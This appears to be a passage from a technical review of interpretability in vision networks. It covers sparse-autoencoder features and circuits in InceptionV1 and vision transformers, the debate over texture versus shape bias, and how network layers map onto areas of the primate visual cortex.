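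*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) followed this up by training autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. A *k*-sparse autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest features at each position, here 32, and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty *λ*. In mixed4d, features for parts of animals had roughly 40 to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. This is a strong concentration, since the branch has only 64 of the layer's 528 units, but about half of a typical feature's weight is still in the other branches.

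Bozoukov also found a counterpart to the dog-head circuit among features. Features in mixed4b for left-facing and right-facing animals both contribute to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which then contributes to features in mixed4d for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. The first step is another union over cases. The second is harder to describe as assembly, since a face is not part of a leg, and the face may instead serve as evidence that legs are nearby. This is a single example, and Bozoukov matched features between layers by deleting related activity and looking for the largest change, which is a fairly loose method.

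### Are the features really in the network?

A sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, so researchers have to show that its features belong to the network they are studying. One worry is that the dictionary changes from run to run. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on several vision models four times each, changing only the random seed, and reports that standard designs are unstable. Its remedy restricts each dictionary direction to a mixture of real data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the runs with this remedy all started from the same dictionary, so their agreement is weak evidence of stability. In one version, the two dictionaries being compared were identical throughout training.

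Because of this instability, researchers should not treat one dictionary as the definitive list of features. The features in it could still be true, because two runs might find different subsets of the same true features.

A sparse autoencoder may also reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, which keeps only the *k* strongest features, recovered 43%, and it recovered almost all of them when every feature was equally common. The choice of design therefore matters a great deal,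 but all four designs risk missing rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. On language-model activity, these scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked just as well for editing the model's behaviour. Calling them "random" somewhat overstates the case, because one version let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning. Still, since partly random autoencoders do almost as well as fully trained ones on these tests, a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

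In their study of vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, so they could check whether the matching feature changes. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders. They also found that a larger dictionary can make the features match the attributes less well.

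Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. In every combination, the autoencoder reconstructed the vision model's activity well, explaining at least 89% of the variance, but the usual measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues added a measure in which a language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a feature responds to and predicts how strongly it responds to other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual strength never exceeded 0.43. The captions lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect poor captions as well as poor features. In a survey of 16 people, this measure agreed moderately with human performance, but the comparison covered only two features and 14 images.

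A deeper objection is that a feature may not be a single direction. Fel and colleagues found one continuous representation of curve orientation in InceptionV1. They argue that Gorton's extra curve detectors are as much an artefact as the gaps they fill, because the autoencoder only cuts the loop of orientations into finer slices than the units do. If they are right, the double curve unit may not have needed splitting.

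To show that the problem is general, Fel and colleagues made artificial data by adding together points from known loops, spheres and similar shapes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% of the variance of each shape, while versions that group directions into small blocks recovered 93 to 97%. The test favoured the block versions because the data matched their assumptions exactly. DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, offered no known answer to compare with, but blocks described its activity more compactly than single directions did. The average block used only about three dimensions, even when sixteen were available.

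Continuous features could also explain some of the instability, because two runs that cut the same loop at different points would produce different dictionaries. Such features would further weaken the fourth expectation, because the feature would then be a small region of a layer's activity rather than a unit or a direction.

### Composition between features

Despite these problems, features show much more clearly than units how current vision models combine information. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. One had learned from labels, DINOv2 from images alone, and CLIP from matching images with captions. In a blind comparison on the model trained on labels, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features more interpretable than units in every layer. People found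 the middle layers hardest to interpret. Features there included the gap between two objects and the vanishing point of a scene, neither of which is part of an object.

The same study then built circuits from units and from features and tested how well each reproduced the model's decisions. It kept only the circuit active, replaced the other units or features with typical values, and calculated

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_full − *m*_empty),

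where *m* is the model's score for the correct class. If the full model scores 10, the model with everything replaced scores 2 and the circuit alone scores 8, faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Circuits of units | Circuits of features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled transformer | 61.4% | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 27.5% |
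| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

Sparsity alone may explain part of the gap between units and features. Only a few features are active for any image, so a small circuit can include most of the relevant ones, while a circuit with the same number of units leaves out more of the activity. Transformers may also have more polysemantic units than convolutional networks, so the gap may be smaller in InceptionV1. Still, small circuits of units in CLIP were barely better than random ones, so studying that model one unit at a time would explain very little of what it does.

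The feature circuits often progress from simple features to complex ones, as expected. In the labelled transformer, colour contrasts combine into lines, lines into a curve, and lines and curves into a more complex curve, much as in InceptionV1. To recognise a Granny Smith apple, the model first detects green, then round shapes and round fruit, and finally combines colour and shape in a feature specific to that apple.

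Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found a circuit in CLIP that closely resembles the car circuit. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but use the features of earlier layers to predict the output of later ones. For a photograph of a school bus, features for colours and textures lead to features for wheels and windows, which lead to features for a working vehicle and then a school bus.

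To test whether such connections matter, Chen and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most important earlier features for each class with their average values.

| Model | Accuracy unchanged | Ten random features removed | Ten most important removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Labelled transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The features clearly affect the decision, more so in CLIP than in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. This is stronger evidence for the circuits than a plausible diagram, but it does not confirm every connection in them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method only indirectly represents attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between image patches. They also say that the circuits they read from the weights do not fully capture cause and effect.

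Not every sequence of features builds objects from parts, either. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a "hierarchical progression of concepts" in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In its transformer example, the circuit for a photograph of a cauliflower runs from round patterns in balls, flowers and hot-air balloons to a turtle's shell and cherry tomatoes. The features become more specific, but the earlier objects are not parts of the later ones.

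The third expectation therefore holds up better than the fourth, as long as it refers to features rather than units. In InceptionV1, for example, window and wheel features combine into a car feature in mixed4c. The car feature is still present in mixed4d, but the units that carry it there mostly detect dogs. It is uncertain how general this pattern is, because researchers still lack a reliable way to find the right features.

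An object's feature can also include things that are not part of the object. In the labelled transformer, the feature for a freight car combines a container, wheels and graffiti. The graffiti is useful evidence because it often appears on ImageNet's freight cars. When the researchers removed such misleading features from seven classes, the model's score for telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed.

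## Texture bias: do the networks use the shapes they detect?

The fifth expectation is that a network's stages build up the shape of an object and that the final decision depends on that shape. The curve units of InceptionV1 show that a classifier can contain shape features. But the same layers contain units for texture and fur, and a network could detect a shape without using it to choose a label. It could also use pieces of a shape, such as the curve of a handle, but not how they fit together.

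Supporting this expectation therefore requires evidence that shape features exist inside the network, that its decisions depend on them, and that it combines local pieces into a global shape. Much of the argument over texture bias comes from treating these three claims as one.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In 2016, the expectation that networks use the shapes they detect looked sound. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape. The networks also predicted people's shape judgements on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed.

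Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reached a very different conclusion. They first tested silhouettes and edge drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. That result was ambiguous because the networks had learned from photographs, which look very different from such drawings. So they made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture came from different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the resulting image an Indian elephant.

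They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, in 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the experiment had classified the original pictures and textures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern intended to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. If *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture, then

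shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

| | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Despite its curve detectors, InceptionV1 went by texture about twice as often as by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survive, but texture no longer helps predict the label. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and it became more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blurring. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while those of a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of stylised ones.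 The architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does not produce this result.

### Classifying from small patches

A network might neglect shape partly because it can do well without it. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that cannot use the overall shape of a large object. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 filters reduced to 1×1, so that each unit in its last convolutional layer depends on a small square of the image. The network scores each square separately for every class and averages the scores across squares to choose the label, so rearranging the squares would not change the result.

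A BagNet that used squares 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, had the correct label among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The squares that count most towards a class are sometimes odd. For example, fingers in front of a greenish background are strong evidence for a tench, because anglers in ImageNet hold the fish up for the camera. A BagNet also ignores how the squares are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

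These results show that a network can label ImageNet photographs without global shape, but not that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge therefore scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but lost the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images very hard to recognize. The test somewhat favors VGG-16, since the scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's hidden units. The method also does not work for ResNets, and researchers do not fully understand why.

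Their other test applies more widely. If masking one part of a photograph lowers a BagNet's score for "bicycle" by 2 and masking a distant part lowers it by 3, masking both lowers it by exactly 5, because each part contributes independently. A network that needs a wheel and a frame in the right relation might lose 4 when either is masked and also 4 when both are. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks resembled BagNets less, because distant parts interacted more.

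This account can be compatible with InceptionV1's car unit, which needs windows above wheels. Like a BagNet, InceptionV1 averages its last layer's outputs over all positions before it classifies, but each of those outputs can depend on a much larger part of the image. The network can therefore use the layout of a whole object, although its training doesn't require it to when smaller pieces are enough.

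### What the training data contribute

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of the bias, first checking whether texture is easier for a convolutional network to learn. Their fairest test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different, larger letter, so "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

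Image preparation during training mattered more. Standard training shows the network random crops that may cover as little as 8% of a photograph, so a crop can contain plenty of a dog's fur and very little of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series, they kept random crops but added colour distortion, blur and noise, required each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph, and trained for longer. This network's shape bias reached 62.2% without any stylised training images. But its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, which suggests that using texture helps on ImageNet.

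Changing the architecture had less effect. A network that replaced convolution with attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a comparable ResNet-50. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%, no higher than the other models.

In the same study, Hermann and colleagues also tested whether the networks had information about shape, separately from whether they used it. They froze the trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from the activity of one layer. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

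| Layer | Shape named correctly | Texture named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional stage | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final averaging | 66.2% | 80.9% |

AlexNet contained more accessible information about shape than about texture, although its decisions favoured texture. Shape became harder to read out in later layers, so the last steps of both networks seem to discard some shape information.

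This is good evidence that a network can represent shape without relying on it. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) use the term "latency problem" for the possibility that stronger cues overshadow the shape information a network holds. But successful decoding does not show what form that information takes. The new classifier had to distinguish only 16 categories and might have done so from fragments of outline, without any representation of the whole object.

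### What the conflict images measure

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the style transfer used to make cue-conflict images spreads texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the image receives much more evidence of texture. They also suspect that the silhouette icons people clicked on encouraged answers based on shape.

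Some of the textures also contained shapes. For some manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, such as a mass of bottles. A network that labels such a picture "bottle" may be recognising small bottle shapes.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could recognise the two cues by asking 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues had also noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. If people cannot agree on what a texture depicts, their preference for shape partly reflects which cue they could recognise.

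The shape-bias ratio hides this difficulty because it excludes every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a network that scores 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises both cues ten times as often. A network can also raise its shape bias by getting worse at recognising texture.

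In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels a network is allowed to choose. Restricting it to a few of ImageNet's 1,000 labels can turn its second or third guess into its answer. For a large set of convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues found that the top choice matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when all labels were allowed. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and images.

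An earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the stimuli. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, left the background plain, and showed them to VGG-19 with all 1,000 labels available. Its first choice was the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4 and something else for the other 31. The ratio gives a shape bias of 56%, but it is more natural to say that the network failed to recognise most of the images. VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals.

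People and networks still responded very differently to the same cue-conflict images. But the experiment measures which cue determines the response when shape and texture conflict, and they rarely conflict in ordinary photographs. A figure such as 22% therefore does not measure the share of a network's ordinary decisions that depends on shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained, to measure what ordinary recognition depends on. They tested 20 people and 12 networks, using 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while mostly keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs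 to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
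| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the small tiles moved than when the filter smoothed the surfaces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. EfficientNet is a newer network that does not share the improvement.

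The comparison between shape and texture is less secure, because the two manipulations differ in strength. By the study's measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depends heavily on texture could still keep 80% of its accuracy with half the texture remaining.

The shuffle may also remove more than shape. Its tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel square fits wholly inside one tile at only about 2% of positions. Shuffling would therefore break up most of the squares a BagNet depends on, even though a BagNet ignores how its squares are arranged. A large loss of accuracy shows that the network needs intact pieces wider than a few pixels, but not whether those pieces are bits of outline or samples of a coarse texture.

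The 28% is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. First, Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Accepting the network's top choice instead raises the figure to 36%. Second, the shuffle creates artificial lines between tiles. In a control with an 8×8 grid, adding only these lines to the unshuffled photographs brought the standard ResNet-50 down to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle. The lines therefore reduce performance considerably, but moving the tiles reduces it much more.

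The balance of cues also depends on what the network has to classify. For 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, disrupting local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50's performance more than the filter did. Zebras, spiders' webs, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes the shuffle affected least, as one would expect from their distinctive surfaces. The same architecture depended much more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on aerial and satellite photographs, and often on colour when they trained it on medical images. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that the data matter more than the architecture.

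### Two attempts at a fairer comparison

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply directly to Burgert's study by trying to equalise the damage. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, without using a neural network, and calculate *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

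SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(clean).

If *J* falls from 2 to 1.5, the index is 0.25, so a quarter of the separation between categories has been lost. Jiang and colleagues then compared networks at similar values of the index, using blur to reduce texture and smooth warping to disrupt shape. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape.

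Matching the damage is an improvement, but the study also replaced the shuffle with warping, which bends outlines while leaving neighbouring pieces connected. A network that relies on local shape might therefore still perform well on warped images. Blur damages outlines as well as surfaces. In a representative case, it cut one measure of edge preservation to 57% of its original value. Two changes that do equal damage to hand-designed measurements may also do unequal damage to the features a network uses. The study weakens the claim that local shape matters more than texture, but it does not firmly establish the reverse.

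Kim and colleagues criticize Burgert's study more briefly, saying that it does not fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The first point is consistent with the 52% figure. The second is weaker because the study's ratios compare each network with its own performance on unaltered photographs, which was at least 86% for every network.

Their alternative presents the cues separately. They chose ten kinds of object that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Then they made images containing only the relevant cue. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among its guesses, so a second place counts as 0.5.

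In the new test, texture accounted for 0.49 of the ordinary ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, so the network was almost equally sensitive to both. On the old cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues measured a texture preference of 0.77 for the same kind of network. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. It raises shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but in the new test it made networks no more sensitive to either cue. The more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to be more sensitive to both.

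Separate scores are more informative than a single ratio, but the shape images and the texture images show different objects, each chosen because one cue identifies it well. The benchmark therefore measures how well a network recognises a clock by its shape or a strawberry by its surface, but not which cue the network relies on in a photograph of a dog, where both are available. Kim and colleagues also judged their benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected from various kinds of training, which makes those results weaker evidence about the networks.

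These experiments indicate that standard networks use both shape and texture, but critics have not yet accepted any measurement of how much each contributes.

### Pieces of outline or whole shapes?

Most of these experiments don't show how much of an object's shape a network uses at once. Baker and colleagues found the first strong hint. VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five guesses for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, so it could get some information from an outline. Its mistakes suggested that it relied on local edges more than on the overall shape. People recognized a bear drawn with simplified, mostly straight edges, but the network's guesses included a warplane and a stretcher, which also have straight edges.

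They tested this idea on six silhouettes that the network could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. First they rearranged the parts of each object while preserving most of the local contours. VGG-19's top five labels included the correct one for five of the six objects, while people who saw the images for one second identified 23%. Then they restored the original shapes and gave them sawtooth edges. People identified 92% of these, but the network failed on all six.

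Six images are very few, and the sawtooth edges may have added a misleading cue as well as removing a useful one, since the network often classified the images as breeds of curly-haired dog. The network also gave the correct label about 2.3 times as much probability, on average, when the silhouette was intact as when its parts were rearranged. Still, VGG-19 differed so sharply from people that it would be surprising if it relied mainly on global shape.

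In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder followed this up with silhouettes cut across the middle and reassembled with the lower half flipped. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) adds that changes meant to make the networks more like brains did not help. Elder speculated that networks would need to learn tasks beyond naming categories.

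In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical object leaves its outline unchanged. For a stricter test, they used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it names both pictures correctly. If it ignores the arrangement of the tiles, it will give the same answer twice and fail. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

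| Model | What it learned from | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models approached human performance. ResNet-50 did poorly, but better than a network insensitive to arrangement would. If its successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 16.7% would mean that it recognised about 41% of the individual pictures, compared with 11% by guessing. Some of its failures may also be unrelated to arrangement, since the pictures imitate paintings and ResNet-50 was trained on photographs.

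The networks' internal activity makes that excuse less convincing. Doshi and colleagues compared each network's activity for different pairs of pictures. In every layer of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles produced more similar activity than two wolves made from different tiles. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large model trained with captions. But past the middle of that network, the object began to matter more, and by the end, sharing tiles made no difference to how similar the activity was.

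They also tested how DINOv2 does this by limiting attention between image patches, one layer at a time. The score collapsed when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with neighbours up to two patches away, but hardly changed when they could exchange it only with more distant patches. This is direct evidence, which the cue-conflict test could not provide, that the decision depends on relations across the object.

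Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised networks' shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all the models, differences in shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the anagram score. A network with a shape bias of 81% may therefore have learned to ignore texture and rely more on local contours, without learning to recognise whole shapes.

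Architecture alone does not explain the high scores. The SigLIP and label-trained versions of ViT-B/16 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.0% and 76.4%, but their anagram scores differ by more than 50 percentage points. The two models were trained on different images and with different objectives, so the gap could come from either or both.

*Computational origins of shape perception* reports that general-purpose models develop shape perception when they learn from what people or newborn chicks see as they move around. The researchers removed different kinds of experience from the training data and found that varied views linked in time drove the learning. ImageNet's separate photographs contain no such sequences, which could be one reason networks trained on them make so little use of global shape. But training on captioned images was enough for SigLIP, so moving through the world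 cannot be the only way to learn to use shape.

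## Do successive layers match successive areas of the visual cortex?

A network that relies on shape less than people do could still process images in the same order as the brain. In primates, the pathway from V1 to IT, called the ventral stream, supports object recognition. If a network follows the same order, its early layers should predict V1's responses best, its middle layers V4's and its late layers IT's. Neuroscientists began reporting this pattern in 2014, and it became the best-known evidence that the hierarchy describes both the brain and the networks.

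### Measuring the match

Researchers show the same images to a network and to an animal or person. For each recorded cell, they look for weights that turn one layer's activity into a prediction of the cell's response:

*r̂*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*),

where *a*ᵢ(*x*) is the response of unit *i* to image *x*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. They fit the weights on some of the images and score the predictions on the rest. New images are essential because a layer can have many more units than there are images, and a fit with that much freedom can reproduce almost anything it has already seen. Ridge regression, a common choice, also penalises large weights.

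Even a perfect model would not explain all the variance in a cell's responses, because the cell responds differently each time the same image is shown. Repeating images makes it possible to estimate how much of the variance is noise, and the rest is the noise ceiling. If the variance is 10 and 4 of it is noise, a model that accounts for 3 has explained 3/6, or 50%, of the explainable variance.

A high score shows that some weighted combination of a layer's units carries the information in the cell's response, even if no single unit behaves like the cell.

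### The results that made the correspondence famous

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 IT sites and 128 V4 sites in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects such as cars and faces at different positions, sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds.

The researchers first compared thousands of small convolutional networks with random filter weights, varying 57 settings, including the number of layers and the range of the weights. Networks that classified objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen networks and 0.78 among networks selected for classification without neural data. The researchers then used a separate set of images, with entirely different objects, to search combinations of deeper networks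 and choose one with four layers.

The top layer of this network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the next-best model, a model of V2. Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical model given every image's category. It predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4, so sorting objects into the same categories does not fully account for the network's match to these areas.

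Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, extended the comparison down to V1 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of cells. They used scans of one person who had viewed grey photographs, 1,750 for fitting and 120 for testing, and assigned each voxel to the layer of an eight-layer network that best predicted its response. The last area in the table, the lateral occipital complex (LOC), is a human brain region that responds to objects.

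| Area | Average best layer | Correlation between predicted and measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The areas are in the expected order, but V1 and V4 are only 1.2 layers apart on average. The analysis covers only 13% of the voxels in the person's occipital cortex, because the network predicted the others no better than chance. When Güçlü and van Gerven used single channels instead of whole layers, each channel predicted many voxels, and each voxel was predicted by many channels. The correspondence is therefore between populations of channels and voxels, and does not support the expectation that one unit carries one feature.

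The pattern also appears outside the ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports that late layers matched regions further forward in the brain in both the ventral stream and the dorsal stream, which is more involved in space and action. The choice of measure affects this result. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), the usual regression from a trained AlexNet predicted the dorsal stream slightly better than the ventral, with correlations of 0.232 and 0.180. A comparison based on sparse components of the brain's responses gave 0.058 for the dorsal stream and 0.187 for the ventral. So regression can give similar scores to regions that represent images in quite different ways.

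### V1 matches a layer well past the first

Since V1 and a network's first layer both contain oriented filters, one would expect them to match. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 166 cells from two macaques, using photographs and textures derived from those photographs. It compared the 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19 with simpler models of V1.

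| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per cell, followed by a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| Bank of Gabor filters and energy-model units | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% |

The best layer was conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer, which also contains units that respond to a texture anywhere in their receptive field. It may have scored best simply because its units have receptive fields of the right size. Cadena and colleagues checked this by enlarging and shrinking the images before passing them to VGG-19. The best layer shifted towards the one with matching receptive fields, but conv3_1 at the original scale still gave the highest score. A layer from the previous group came close with smaller images, so the evidence for conv3_1 in particular is modest.

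The Gabor bank, essentially a collection of simple and complex cells, came within six percentage points of the best network. Cadena and colleagues conclude that V1 needs several more processing steps than the classical models include. However, three layers trained directly on their recordings did almost as well as five layers of VGG-19, and *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* uses only two layers to describe V1 responses in mice and monkeys. A layer's position in a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how many processing steps V1 performs.

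The deeper layers helped with both simple and complex cells, whether broadly or sharply tuned, which suggests that the classical models lack a general operation. One candidate Cadena and colleagues propose is divisive normalization, in which the activity of a surrounding group of cells scales down each cell's response.

### Better classifiers are less orderly

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, found that among 29 networks trained on ImageNet, the better classifiers followed the order of the brain's visual areas less closely. If both systems are hierarchies built for recognition, better classifiers should follow that order more closely. Using fMRI from three people, the researchers identified which of five areas (V1, V2, V3, V4 or the higher visual cortex) best predicted each network unit. They then calculated the rank correlation between the unit's layer and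 the area's place in the sequence, and averaged it with the result of predicting voxels from units. A network scores close to 1 if the best-matching areas progress steadily from V1 to the higher areas across its layers, and close to 0 if every layer contains the same mixture.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| InceptionV1 | 70% | 0.27 |
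| CORnet-S | 75% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% | 0.14 |
| NASNet-Large | 83% | 0.17 |

Predicting one person's brain activity from another's gave 0.59, which is the upper limit. Across all 29 networks, the more accurate ones tended to score lower (correlation −0.73).

Much of the evidence about individual units comes from InceptionV1, so its low score matters here. In most of its layers, the units were spread across the areas with no clear peak. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that this is because each layer runs filters of several sizes side by side. In ResNets, skip connections carry early information past later layers, and the best-matching area moved back and forth between V1 and V3.

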